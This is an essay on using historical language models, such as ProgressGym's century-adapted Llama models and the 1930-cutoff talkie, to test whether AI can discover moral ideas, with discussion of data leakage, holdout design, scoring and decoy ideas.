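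The simplest way to get a stronger historical model is to choose a later cutoff. Evans notes that most of the high-quality data from recent years is still available, so a model trained only on text up to 2019 could be far more capable than talkie. Researchers could test it on many later ideas in science and technology. But moral ideas take longer to gain acceptance, and it would be hard to name many that people first expressed after 2019 and now generally agree are right.

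## ProgressGym and models adapted to the morality of past centuries

The shortage of old text matters less when researchers start with a modern model and train it further on old books. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for nine centuries in *ProgressGym*. They collected 38 GB of books, newspapers, laws, letters and other documents dated between 1221 and 2022, nearly all in English. They used these to make two models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. These 18 models are the natural first place to look for a moral counterpart to the Einstein test.

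Qiu and colleagues, however, built ProgressGym to compare alignment methods, which fit an AI system to human values. They want these methods to keep up with moral change instead of stopping at the preferences of today's raters. They worry about value lock-in: people take some of their opinions from AI systems, the systems learn from people's opinions, and the loop could entrench today's moral mistakes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) later found partial support for this worry. In its simulations, the loop reduced the diversity of beliefs, and in a collection of real chatbot conversations, conceptual diversity fell around the release of new model versions. A high ProgressGym score means that a method kept up with a record of changing values, but no score shows that a model has reached a new moral claim.

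### Moral change as a hidden state

ProgressGym models human values as something an AI system can never observe directly, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. Qiu and colleagues define it with six items, (S, A, T, Ω, O, U). S is the set of possible states of human values, A is the set of things the AI can say to people, and T describes how values change from one state to the next. Ω is the set of replies the AI can get, and O(ω | s, a) is the probability of the reply ω if the AI says a to people whose values are s. U gives the score.

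In the experiments, each step covers a century, and that century's model stands in for its people. The model's parameters are the hidden state. The AI can question the model and learn from its answers before the next century begins.

In the first task, PG-Follow, the AI's actions do not affect the course of history. The AI trains on each century's preferences in turn, and its score depends on how closely its values then resemble that century's.

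PG-Predict uses the same fixed history but gives more credit for resembling later centuries. Suppose there were only three, and the AI's similarity to them was c₁, c₂ and c₃. Its score for one round would be

max(c₁, c₂, c₃) + max(c₂, c₃) + c₃

An AI with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 would score 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.3. If the order were reversed to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, it would score 2.7, because a close match to the last century counts in all three terms. Qiu and colleagues call this a measure of progress and describe their approach as neutral about the direction of progress. In practice, the score counts whatever came later as progress, so a method would gain points for predicting the racial theories of the nineteenth century.

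In PG-Coevolve, the AI also influences the people. In each round, the model representing them trains on answers from the next century's model and then on answers from the AI. The score depends on how closely the people, rather than the AI, come to resemble later centuries.

### How the first methods did

Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of method. A lifelong method trains the AI on the current century's preferences and makes no forecast. An extrapolative method forecasts future preferences and trains the AI on those. Each moral question comes with two answers, and the program records a century's preference between them as +1 or −1. The simplest extrapolation draws a straight line through the last two centuries:

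predicted preference = 2 × (this century) − (last century)

If the preference has just switched from −1 to +1, the prediction is 3, a strong preference for the newer answer. If the preference was +1 in both centuries, the prediction is +1. A more complex version fits a curve to the preferences from three centuries and extends it two centuries ahead.

Both versions predict that a unanimous past will continue. If every century up to the seventeenth had preferred the answer that permits slavery, they would predict the same preference for every later century. They can amplify a change that has started but cannot produce the first objection, which a test for new moral knowledge has to detect. Qiu and colleagues recognise this limit, writing that new concepts seem to be a primary force in moral progress and that it is much less clear how to learn their emergence from historical data. They suggest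 using AI for moral philosophy as a possible remedy.

ProgressGym combined each method with two standard ways to train a model on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to score answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the preferred answers directly. Each combination had a variant that built on the previous century's result, and most also had one that started afresh each time. Where there were two variants, the table gives the better score. All the trials used the 8-billion-parameter models.

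| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, RLHF | Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 4.275 | 7.034 | 23.251 | 31.683 | 38.645 | 36.650 |
| Straight line, one century ahead | 6.238 | 6.947 | 27.156 | 31.328 | failed | 36.538 |
| Curve, two centuries ahead | 6.753 | 6.678 | 29.489 | 30.073 | failed | 38.959 |
| Full marks | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

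The best score for following, 7.034 out of 8, corresponds to an average similarity of 0.88, but the benchmark results include no score for a model that learned nothing to compare it with. If the centuries closely resemble one another, such a model might do nearly as well.

With DPO, the method that made no predictions scored best on the prediction task, and the more ambitious forecast scored worse than the simple one. With RLHF the order was reversed, but it was also reversed in PG-Follow, where looking ahead should be a handicap. This is probably because repeated RLHF sometimes destroyed a model's ability to follow instructions, and rounds without usable answers scored zero. One variant ended with 0.584 out of 8. Qiu and colleagues attribute the two-century forecast's better RLHF results to its stability, and call all the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

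Another reason the coevolution scores are hard to interpret is that the model standing in for the people learns from the next century in every round, whatever the AI contributes. Without a comparison run that leaves out the AI's contributions, nobody can tell how much of the 38.959 score is due to them.

### Turning a model's values into a vector

Nobody can read moral views off billions of parameters, so Qiu and colleagues use a questionnaire. They took 1,868 questions from a set of ambiguous moral dilemmas, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a survey of worldviews, then expanded them to 5,104 with new wordings and scenarios written by a model. The questions cover 19 dimensions, including rules such as not deceiving, concerns such as loyalty, and views of the world. For each question x, let m(x) be the average probability that the model chooses a designated answer, taken over several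 wordings. Let L(x) be a list of 19 zeros and ones that marks the dimensions to which the question belongs. The model's value vector is then

φ = Σ m(x) L(x)

where the sum runs over all the questions. To compare two centuries, Qiu and colleagues calculate the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

similarity = (φ₁ · φ₂) / (|φ₁| |φ₂|)

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Doing this for every pair gives a nine-by-nine matrix. For worldviews, similarity generally falls as centuries get further apart, with some exceptions. For the moral foundations, such as care, fairness and authority, it stays high throughout. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic parts of morality have been relatively stable throughout history.

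They may be right, but the measure would tend to produce that result even if they were wrong. The vectors have no negative components, which keeps cosines high. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for care and 0.6 for authority, while another scores 0.6 for care and 0.9 for authority. The two models have opposite priorities, yet their similarity is 0.92. Vectors of 19 numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would have an average similarity of about 0.75.

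The choice of questions also favours stability. GPT-4 removed questions that required knowledge of a particular period, and the instructions defined a timeless question as one that people could have discussed at any time in the past millennium. This filter is sensible, since a thirteenth-century model should not have to answer questions about data privacy, but moral disagreement between centuries is often about particular institutions. People in 1300 and 2000 could agree that loyalty matters and disagree completely about whether a runaway serf should go back to his lord. The filter would probably keep a question about loyalty and remove one about the serf.

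The worldview questions are better at detecting change. One concerns how to interpret a discovery about the origin of the universe, and its four answers represent traditional, modern, postmodern and "integrated" outlooks. Some drift between centuries is almost to be expected with categories like these. A separate analysis of the texts supports this expectation, since their estimated religious content peaked in the sixteenth century and dropped sharply after the seventeenth.

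### What the century models started from

All 18 models started as copies of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Qiu and colleagues trained each copy further on text from one century, then used about 3,000 samples from modern collections to tune it to answer questions. GPT-4 had selected these samples as timeless and free of moral opinions. Even the thirteenth-century model therefore began with parameters shaped by modern writing, including arguments against slavery and for women's suffrage. Further training changes those parameters, but no step removes particular ideas from them. By the strict definition, these are adapted modern models rather than historical ones.

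Qiu and colleagues also split the old text into chunks and ran it through a modern model, Mistral-7B, to correct scanning errors, remove editorial additions and translate old or foreign language into modern English. The cleaning was incomplete. A sample dated 1269 still opens with a transcriber's note about italics. The sample is an allegory about Saint Francis in readable English, so it must be a much later translation.

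The published answers also show modern habits. When asked about God and the king, the larger thirteenth-century model described a relation of sovereignty and authority, with God as the ultimate ruler. It then added that "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". This general comparison of monarchies reads more like a modern encyclopedia than the words of a subject of Henry III. By contrast, a small Polish model in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), trained from scratch on text from before 1918, continued a phrase about the "Jewish question" with the hostile stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper. It reproduced a prejudice of its period in the period's own terms, but the prompt invited that topic, so the two answers are not directly comparable.

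Shared tuning might also make the models for different centuries more alike. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning both concentrated and shifted their values. The effect is probably smaller in ProgressGym, because its tuning set was small and deliberately neutral, but the models for every century were tuned on the same set.

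Qiu and colleagues report that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. They later trained a second set and compared it with ordinary Llama 3, but published the comparison as charts without drawing a conclusion. A more direct check would be to repeat the project with a different starting model. If the thirteenth-century Llama resembled the twenty-first-century Llama more than it resembled a thirteenth-century model built from a different model, much of the stability would come from the shared starting model.

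A study of word meanings by Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, comes close to this check. They divided text from 1750 to 1940 into five periods of 10 million tokens each. For each period, they adapted Llama-3-8B, the starting point of ProgressGym's smaller models, and trained small models from scratch. One test sentence from 1837 describes a disease of pigs "which the people called cholera", and the models had to supply the last word. The table shows where "cholera" ranked among each model's guesses, and the ranks for models trained from scratch are averages over three training runs.

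| Period of the text | Trained from scratch | Adapted from Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1750–1820 | 12 | 18 |
| 1820–1850 | below 100 | 19 |
| 1850–1880 | 49 | 11 |
| 1880–1910 | 79 | 14 |
| 1910–1940 | below 100 | 11 |

Unadapted Llama 3 ranked the word eighth. Fittschen and colleagues connect the changing ranks in the models trained from scratch with the narrowing of "cholera" from a name for various intestinal complaints to the name of one human disease. Someone who had only the adapted models would conclude that the use of "cholera" had hardly changed in two centuries.

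Moral foundations could look stable for the same reason. ProgressGym used much more text overall, so its training may have overwritten more of Llama 3, and one word is little evidence about morality. Still, the matrix is only weak evidence that moral foundations stayed the same. The evidence that worldviews drifted is stronger, because the drift appeared despite a shared starting model and a measure that keeps similarities high.

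### Why predicting a later century is not a holdout

PG-Predict gives an AI the preferences of earlier centuries and tests whether it can match later ones. This is not a true temporal holdout, because the AI and the models representing each century all come from the same modern model, whose training data already includes later moral ideas. The questionnaire also lists the possible answers, so the AI can choose the later one without having to generate it. At best, a high score shows that a method can find a trend in a fixed set of answers.

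Further training on old text does not solve the problem. In another of Fittschen and colleagues' sentences, a driver is selling his car because he is tired of the police towing it to a car pound. This meaning of "pound" dates from 1970. The Llama model adapted to text from 1750 to 1820 ranked "pound" as its first guess, while the model trained from scratch for the same period did not rank it in its top 100.

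A correct guess is not always a leak, because context can give the answer away. When a sentence mentioned three golds, the scratch model ranked "silver" about twelfth although the word's use for a medal came later. Stronger models also guess better in general. Fittschen and colleagues therefore divided each model's success with later meanings by its success with earlier ones:

adjusted leakage = (share of later meanings completed) / (share of earlier meanings completed)

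The adapted models still leaked more than the scratch models after this correction.

Prompting a modern model was even less effective in early trials. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue them in the same style. They trained another model to estimate when a text was written, then compared its estimates for GPT-4o's text with those for real passages using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.002 after fine-tuning on about two thousand passages.

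The second result shows that a test of style can easily mislead. Fine-tuning made the prose convincing enough for an automatic judge, but expert readers could still often tell it from real text. The researchers tested the readers on topics that people understood differently before the First World War, such as the disease beriberi, which writers often blamed on a fungus. The readers saw a real passage alongside answers from three models and had to pick the real one. They chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time.

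Modern models have since become much better at imitation, and are now probably a better choice than historical models for a conversation with a plausible Victorian. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested modern models on 866 questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. An automatic judge dated GPT-4o's answers about 79 years too late on average, and GPT-6 Astra's only four years too late. On questions that asked for a passage suited to a particular writer or setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, on a scale where real passages average 90. The tuned version of talkie, the historical model with a 1930 cutoff, scored 32.9.

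The same results make it a poor choice for a holdout test. A modern model imitates the past well partly because it has learned how the past differed from the present. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate those differences, for example by making female characters too pious. If a model already knows which modern opinions to leave out, expressing them later doesn't show that it discovered them.

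The ranking changed when the researchers scored models by the probabilities they gave to real and false answers. Among the models tested this way, the base version of talkie came first. On the questions about suitable passages, it chose correctly 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for its modern twin. Talkie is worse at producing a good answer on request, but its probabilities follow the writing of the period more closely, which is more useful for studying moral change.

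### What a model's moral answers say about the past

Training from scratch removes the modern starting point, but the model's answers, like those of ProgressGym's models, still describe patterns in surviving text, which may differ from what most people believed. *Time Machine Experiments* illustrates this problem with 12 moral questions put to talkie, adapted from old opinion surveys. One asked the model to judge a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household, and to give a reason. The researchers sampled many answers, discarded those that were incoherent or hard to understand, and favoured the most common position.

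In a trial with 240 people, half tried to predict talkie's judgements and half tried to predict GPT-5.5's. Participants rated how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty on a seven-point scale. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Talkie's answers evidently changed how participants saw the past, but they could have done so even if they misrepresented it. *Time Machine Experiments* warns that selecting questions and answers can create the contrast a study reports, and that an interaction with such a model does not establish what people of the period believed. The same caution applies to ProgressGym's century models, even though Qiu and colleagues use them to represent whole populations.

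## How to hold out a moral idea: a test with a 1930 cutoff

A moral holdout would follow the same plan as the physics tests, with a moral idea as the target. Nobody appears to have published such a test as of October 2026. The most practical version would use talkie-1930 alongside its modern twin. The century models that Qiu and colleagues adapted from Llama 3 would not work, because Llama 3's parameters already contained later moral ideas.

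The closest real trial is in *Time Machine Experiments*, where talkie and GPT-5.5 each judged 12 contested practices, including contraception, euthanasia, interracial marriage and the holding of high political office by women. They took opposite sides on ten. Talkie judged interracial marriage "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". A historical model of this size can therefore give a moral verdict and a reason that bears on it. But the researchers chose only practices that a reader in 1930 would have recognised, most of which people had debated for decades. The trial concerned participants' beliefs about the past and didn't require talkie to reach any idea missing from its training text.

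### Why abolition is a poor target

A holdout test depends on when an idea first appeared in writing. The abolition of slavery is probably the first target most people would suggest, since almost everyone now accepts it. Britain ended slavery in most of its empire in 1833, and the United States abolished it in 1865, but written objections to slavery are more than two thousand years older than those laws.

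In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argues against people who think slavery is unjust because it rests on law and force, not nature. Hardly any of their own writing survives, but Aristotle's account of their position does. A filter that removed every abolitionist author from a model's training text would therefore still leave that position in.

Around AD 380, Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, argued in his fourth homily on Ecclesiastes that nobody can own a person. Many other ancient writers told masters to be kind, but did not object to slave-owning itself. The speaker in the biblical text boasts of having acquired male and female slaves. Gregory replies that God made human beings free and gave them power over animals, not over one another, and he asks what price anyone could put on the image of God.

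In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their Quaker meeting a petition against buying and keeping slaves. They argued that we should treat others as we would like to be treated, whatever their descent or colour, and reminded their readers of their own fear of being captured at sea and enslaved in Turkey. The meeting passed the petition to larger meetings, which took no action. Half a century later, Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados, published *All Slave-Keepers That Keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates*. The Quakers disowned him. The Philadelphia Quakers did not forbid their members to own slaves until 1776.

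A model's access to these texts depends on when they were printed and translated. Gregory's homilies had no full English translation until about 1990, so a model trained only on old English books may well lack them. The Germantown petition first appeared in print in 1844, so a model with an 1800 cutoff would lack it too, even though it was written more than a century before that cutoff. Lay's book was in print throughout. A tester who wanted to exclude all such arguments from English text would need a seventeenth-century cutoff, which would leave far too little text to train on.

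A cutoff just before the abolition laws would be even less useful. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) estimated the moral associations of words from the words that appear near them in print, and found slavery already on the border between virtue and vice in the 1800s. A model that condemned slavery after reading text from that time would have taken one side in a public argument. This would only test judgement between existing ideas, though that is worth testing because most people at the time of Lay's book would have chosen the wrong side.

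### Two ideas from after 1930

Peter Singer's case against speciesism looks more promising. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and Singer's *Animal Liberation* came out in 1975. Singer argues that human equality rests on giving similar interests equal weight, whoever has them, not on equal abilities, and that any being that can suffer has interests. Any ability requirement that excluded all animals, such as speech or reasoning, would also exclude infants and some disabled people. He concludes that discounting an animal's pain because of its species is the same kind of mistake as discounting a person's pain because of race.

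Nearly all of this is in a footnote to Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Bentham compares the treatment of animals with that of black slaves, points out that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, and proposes as the test "Can they suffer?" He doesn't reach Singer's practical conclusions, since in the same footnote he accepts eating meat on the ground that a slaughtered animal usually dies faster than a wild one. Henry Salt added those conclusions in *Animals' Rights* (1892), where he condemned the slaughter of animals for food as well as hunting, the feather trade and experiments. In a 1980 preface to Salt's book, Singer wrote that later defenders of animals had added relatively little to its case.

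So if talkie argued against speciesism, it would most likely be drawing on Bentham or Salt. The idea is still useful as a control. Talkie's training text very probably contains Bentham's argument, and a tester can check this by searching the text. If talkie still can't produce the argument, its failure to produce a new idea would only confirm that it is a weak model.

The better of the two targets comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a community that can either conserve its resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for about two centuries and much worse for a long time after that. The choice also changes when couples meet and conceive, so after a few generations it determines who exists. The people who live with the effects of depletion would never have been born under conservation. If their lives are still worth living, depletion has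 not made them worse off, and it seems to have made no one else worse off either. Yet most people think it would be wrong. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

The obvious precursor is Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Sidgwick held that people's happiness matters equally whenever they live, and that a utilitarian should judge the size of a population by multiplying the number of people by their average happiness. On this view, a population of 150 with an average happiness of 8 is better than a population of 100 with an average of 10, because its total happiness is 1,200 rather than 1,000. But Sidgwick was asking how many people there should be. He did not point out that different policies produce different people, or ask whom a bad policy would then harm.

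The literature on animals contains a closer precursor. Some meat-eaters argued that farm animals benefit from the demand for meat, since nobody would breed them without it. Salt replied in "The Logic of the Larder" (1914) that existence can't benefit an animal, because before it exists there is nothing that could be better or worse off. They disagreed about whether a practice can wrong those who owe their existence to it, which is a large part of Parfit's problem. Salt does not seem to have applied the point to future generations of people. A tester who looked for precursors only under "posterity" and "population" would miss Salt's essay.

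Eugenicists also came close to Parfit's argument. They spoke of a child's right to be "well born", as if the same child could have had better parents. His argument shows what is wrong with that phrase, but people could use it without noticing the problem.

A tester who knows these precursors can define the target precisely. To pass, an answer would have to note that the policy changes who will be born, infer that later people are no worse off than they would otherwise have been, and recognise that this is a problem for anyone who thinks the policy wrongs them. An answer that only repeated Salt's point about existence would fail. The tester has to write down these criteria before reading any answers, since it is easy to be generous to a historical model whose answer comes close.

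Parfit's problem has no accepted solution, and some philosophers respond that depletion would not be wrong. This matters less because the test only requires a model to find the problem, and hardly any philosopher denies that there is one. Thomas Schwartz, Robert Adams and Gregory Kavka all published versions of the point between 1978 and 1982, which is some evidence that people who had not heard of the problem could find it.

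### Where to put the cutoff

A tester could also exclude precursors by choosing an earlier cutoff. Stopping before 1892 would exclude Salt's book, before 1874 Sidgwick, and before 1789 Bentham's footnote. Each earlier cutoff also removes text the model needs to learn to write and reason. The surprise figures below, from Luo and colleagues, cover events before each base model's own cutoff. Lower is better, and the modern model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.855.

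| Cutoff | Model | Training text | Surprise, bits per byte | Main precursors left in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | talkie | 260 billion tokens | 1.138 | Bentham, Sidgwick, Salt's book and essay |
| 1913 | TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens | 1.235 | Bentham, Sidgwick, Salt's book |
| 1900 | GPT-1900 | 22 billion tokens | 1.455 | Bentham, Sidgwick, Salt's book |
| 1875 | TimeCapsuleLLM | London texts, 1800–1875 | 1.650 | Bentham, Sidgwick |

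The models also differ in size and design, and each score covers a different set of events, so the cutoff is not the only cause of the decline. Still, no available model with a cutoff early enough to exclude Sidgwick could plausibly follow Parfit's argument, even if someone explained it.

An earlier cutoff can remove the facts an idea depends on along with its precursors. Parfit's argument depends on the fact that a child conceived a month later would come from a different egg and sperm and be a different person. Biologists first observed the nuclei of egg and sperm joining in the 1870s. In Bentham's time, many naturalists believed that every human being had existed in miniature since the Creation, inside an ancestor's egg or sperm. Training on their books would give a model little evidence that timing affects who is born.

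For Parfit's problem, then, a 1930 cutoff is about right, and the tester could delete the few close precursors and retrain. Deletion is much less practical for Singer's argument, because so many authors quoted Bentham. Deletion will also become harder as historical collections grow. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's developers plan to add languages other than English, which would make the model stronger but might also add Gregory of Nyssa's writings to its training data.

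Models that share a design but have different cutoffs would help with all of this. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes one such family, Ranke-4B, whose models each have four billion parameters and 80 billion tokens of training data, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. If the 1946 version reached an idea much more often than the 1913 version, the tester would know to look for the reason in text from the years between those cutoffs.

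### Three ways to score an answer

Suppose the tester asks whether a nation that burns all its coal within two generations wrongs the people who will live there three centuries later. The question suits the period because British economists had worried about coal since the 1860s. The tester does not mention that different people would be born if the nation conserved its coal.

One method is to give talkie several possible answers and calculate the probability it assigns to each. The target answer might be "It does them no wrong, for had we been thrifty, others would have been born in their stead." The rival answers should be just as short and in the same Edwardian style. The first could say that the nation does no wrong because posterity will have found a better fuel, the second that persons unborn can have no rights, and the third that the nation does wrong because it takes what belongs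 to them. An answer's score is the average log probability of its tokens, much like the surprise measure with the sign reversed.

Some answers score well whatever the question, simply because they are in familiar language. The tester can correct for this by subtracting the score the same answer gets after an unrelated question:

fit = score(answer | coal question) − score(answer | unrelated question)

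The target should then have a better fit than its rivals, over many different wordings.

Base talkie can make at least crude distinctions of this kind. In a check on 12 items for *Time Machine Experiments*, its average surprise rose from 4.605 to 5.373 per token when the researchers attached answers to the wrong questions. Over a ten-token answer, that difference makes the mismatched version about two thousand times less probable. But a model's probabilities follow the writing it learned from, where a new idea should be improbable. A low probability for the target could therefore mean that talkie can't arrive at the idea, or just that nobody in 1930 wrote such things.

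The tester can instead leave the question open and have judges compare talkie's answers with the target. This comes closest to what people mean by having an idea, and it requires a neutral question. *AI Like It's 1930* (Bilder, 2025) proposes a similar test for science, inventions and the arts, in which researchers may not use information, terms or ideas from after the cutoff. For a moral test, the question should also leave out words such as "wrong" or "cruel" where possible. *Time Machine Experiments* did this by turning questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences that named only the practice.

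Even then, talkie could misinterpret a prompt. It treated a sentence about a woman ending a pregnancy as one about childbirth, and adding the word "deliberately" fixed this. When the prompt continued a sentence with "because", talkie tended to repeat its verdict as the reason. Replacing "because" with "The reason is that" stopped this. Failures like these aren't evidence about a model's moral abilities, so the tester needs to try several wordings on topics unrelated to the target and then settle on the best ones.

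The choice between the base and tuned versions is also difficult. The tuned version, *talkie-1930-13b-it*, learned partly from etiquette manuals, which teach people to fit in. *token and taboo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar concern about modern models, suggesting that training them to be harmless by current standards might interfere with their ability to question moral taboos. It gives the example of someone in America in 1850 who saw nothing wrong with interracial relationships. The base version has no such training, but it is worse at following questions. Tuning does not fully solve that problem. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues found that the tuned version struggled with complicated questions even when it only had to fill a gap in a passage. A tester should probably run both versions and distrust any result that differs between them.

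If talkie never reaches the target unaided, the tester can add hints and record how strong they have to be. For a mild hint, the tester would tell the model to consider every way the policy could affect later generations. For a stronger one, the tester would mention that the price of coal influences where people live and whom they marry. For the strongest, the tester would state that different children would therefore be born, but not raise the question of whether anyone was worse off. The tester would also try false hints of the same length, for instance that the population will grow. If the model builds an equally confident moral argument on every hint, it is only elaborating on what it was given. The modern twin should get the same hints for comparison.

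Hints change what the test measures. The Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar* argues that solving an ethical problem is often secondary to "the task of seeing the world as needing correction", and doubts that an AI without this "corrective vision" would have objected to the Tuskegee study. In that study, American health officials observed black men with untreated syphilis for forty years, starting in 1932. A model that explains what was wrong after a tester mentions consent has shown that it can reason about consent. If it raises consent after reading only the study's plan, it has also recognized that there was something to object to. Testers could use hints to measure how far talkie is from Parfit's problem, but only the open question could show that it had found the problem.

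### How often a match happens by chance

Open questions produce many answers, and some will match the target by accident. A vague remark about posterity may strike a judge as near enough, or a muddled sentence may happen to contain the right thought. If each answer has a probability p of matching in this way, and the answers are independent, the probability of at least one match in n answers is

P(at least one match) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

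With p = 0.005, or one answer in 200, and 500 answers, this is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.082 = 0.918

A model with no insight would therefore produce at least one match about 92% of the time. Even with only 100 answers, it would do so 39% of the time, so the rule that talkie's developers used for programming, one success in 100 attempts, would not work here.

Counting the matches is more useful than checking whether there was one. In 500 answers, chance would produce 2.5 matches on average. Six or more would occur about 4% of the time, and seven or more about 1.4%, so a tester could require at least seven. The threshold has to be higher if there are more targets. With 20 later ideas on the list, each with the same 0.5% rate, almost one random answer in ten would match something.

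The test depends on knowing p, the rate of chance matches. To estimate it, the tester can mix in control answers, which are talkie's answers to unrelated questions such as whether a man should leave his estate to his eldest son, without telling the judges which are which. The control group has to be large. Two matches among 400 control answers would suggest a rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could easily be as high as 1.8%. Chance would then produce nine matches in 500 on average, making the requirement of seven useless.

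The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to one question are usually alike. If talkie tends to repeat a phrase that the judges happen to accept, the phrase may turn up 30 times and look like overwhelming evidence. A tester should therefore collect answers to many differently worded questions and count how many of the questions produce a match.

### Ideas that looked like progress

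A model could pass all these checks and still have no moral insight. If it proposes radical ideas of every kind, some will be ones that people later accepted. It could also pass by extending a simple trend. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern* (Leach et al., 2023) found that words for moral concern became more closely associated with words for people, animals and the environment during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. A model trained on text up to 1930 could learn the earlier part of this trend and extrapolate it. It would reach concern for animals, but might go on to condemn eating vegetables, like the philosopher who argues for their rights in the 1901 edition of Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon*.

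The test therefore needs decoys, ideas that once looked progressive but were later rejected. Eugenics is the clearest example. In 1930, many scientists and reformers thought deciding who should have children was an enlightened way to reduce suffering. The United States Supreme Court had upheld compulsory sterilisation in 1927 by eight votes to one. G. K. Chesterton had attacked the movement in *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922), but a reader in 1930 could easily have taken him for the reactionary. A model that chose whatever sounded modern would have endorsed eugenics.

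It would be unfair to compare eugenics with Parfit's problem, because eugenics was already in print and talkie can endorse it by repeating its training data, while it would have to work out Parfit's problem. Eugenics should be paired with an idea that people were debating at the same time and later accepted, such as letting married women keep their jobs. For Parfit's problem, the decoy should also date from after 1930. One candidate is the economist Kenneth Boulding's 1964 proposal to limit population by giving people tradable licences to have children. The proposal was new and well meant, but hardly anyone would defend it now.

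Suppose talkie produced Parfit's problem in 20 of 500 answers and, when asked about overcrowding, recommended something like Boulding's licences in 20 of 500. Twenty matches is far more than chance would explain, so the model would have shown some inventiveness, but no ability to tell the better idea from the worse one. To measure that ability, the tester also has to record whether talkie supports each idea or only mentions it, because a model may bring up licences to condemn them. A clear difference in support between targets and decoys would count as moral insight if it held across many pairs, since one pair could easily go the right way by luck.

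### Whose morality is the answer key

One objection to this test is that people alive now choose the targets and decoys, and committed eugenicists would reverse them. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) describes the sceptic's view that people who accept the mainstream morality of their own time will judge it better than earlier ones, and that this is "pretty close to just being an analytic truth", meaning one that follows from the words alone. Someone raised on Spartan warrior values would have thought our culture had gone wrong. An essay in The Philosopher raises a related problem. Most of its readers instantly judge ancient slavery to have been wrong, yet it is hard to show that this judgement is more than a report of how they feel.

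The complaint is largely correct about eugenics and working wives as test items, and careful sampling will not fix it. It has less force against Parfit's problem. Whether a different policy would lead to different births is a question of biology, and a careful reader in 1930 could have considered, without sharing any modern values, whether people can be worse off than if they had never existed. Testers can favour targets like this, where someone from before the cutoff could check most of the steps. They can also claim less, since a pass need not show that the later thinkers were right.

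Schwitzgebel outlines a way to test whether later moral views deserve any extra trust. He imagines 26 values, each of which a culture can hold at a strength from −1 to +1. These values drift without direction under the random walk theory, but tend towards the correct settings under the arc of history theory. For example, if the arc of history theory were true and the correct setting for racial equality were +0.8, cultures near that point should stay there or return, while a culture at −0.6 should move towards it over time, with setbacks. Researchers could look for such patterns in a survey of many cultures over centuries or millennia. Schwitzgebel offers only an outline and admits that such a study would be hard to do well.

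A survey of how cultures' values change over time would be harder still to interpret. On a scale with fixed ends, a culture that starts at −0.6 has more room to move up than down, so even a random walk will on average carry it towards the middle. A rise from −0.6 to 0 is therefore no evidence of moral progress. Researchers would need to see cultures gather around a point away from the middle and stay there. They would also need cultures that developed separately, since a value can spread by conquest or trade. And a value may persist because it makes a society rich or stable rather than because it is correct. Good results would still make the answer key more credible, because they would at least rule out random drift.

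### Whether moral truths can be worked out from one another

A holdout test makes sense only if the remaining text contains enough to recover the missing idea. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that truths in general can be recovered in this way, because they form a "relatively simple web" that connects true things but not lies. Queloz (2025) replies in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that the web may not extend to ethics.

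Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher to show how the web works where it exists. A three-by-three grid contains a single x, which is not in the top row, the bottom row, or the right-hand square of the middle row. These facts exclude all three squares of the right-hand column, so someone who deleted the further fact that the x is not in that column could work it out again. Geography and physics have much of this redundancy, so a model can in principle fill gaps and correct mistakes in its training text on those subjects.

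Moral truths may imply one another much less than factual truths do. Queloz relies on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, that they often conflict, and that no common scale or fixed ranking settles the conflicts. For example, honesty may require a remark that kindness forbids. Both demands may be sound, and whoever acts on one has reason to regret neglecting the other. When two beliefs about geography conflict, by contrast, at least one is false, so the conflict is a reason to look for the error. A model that treated every moral conflict as an error to remove would end up with a more consistent but less accurate picture of morality. And if moral truths do not imply one another, no model, however capable, could infer one that is missing from its training data.

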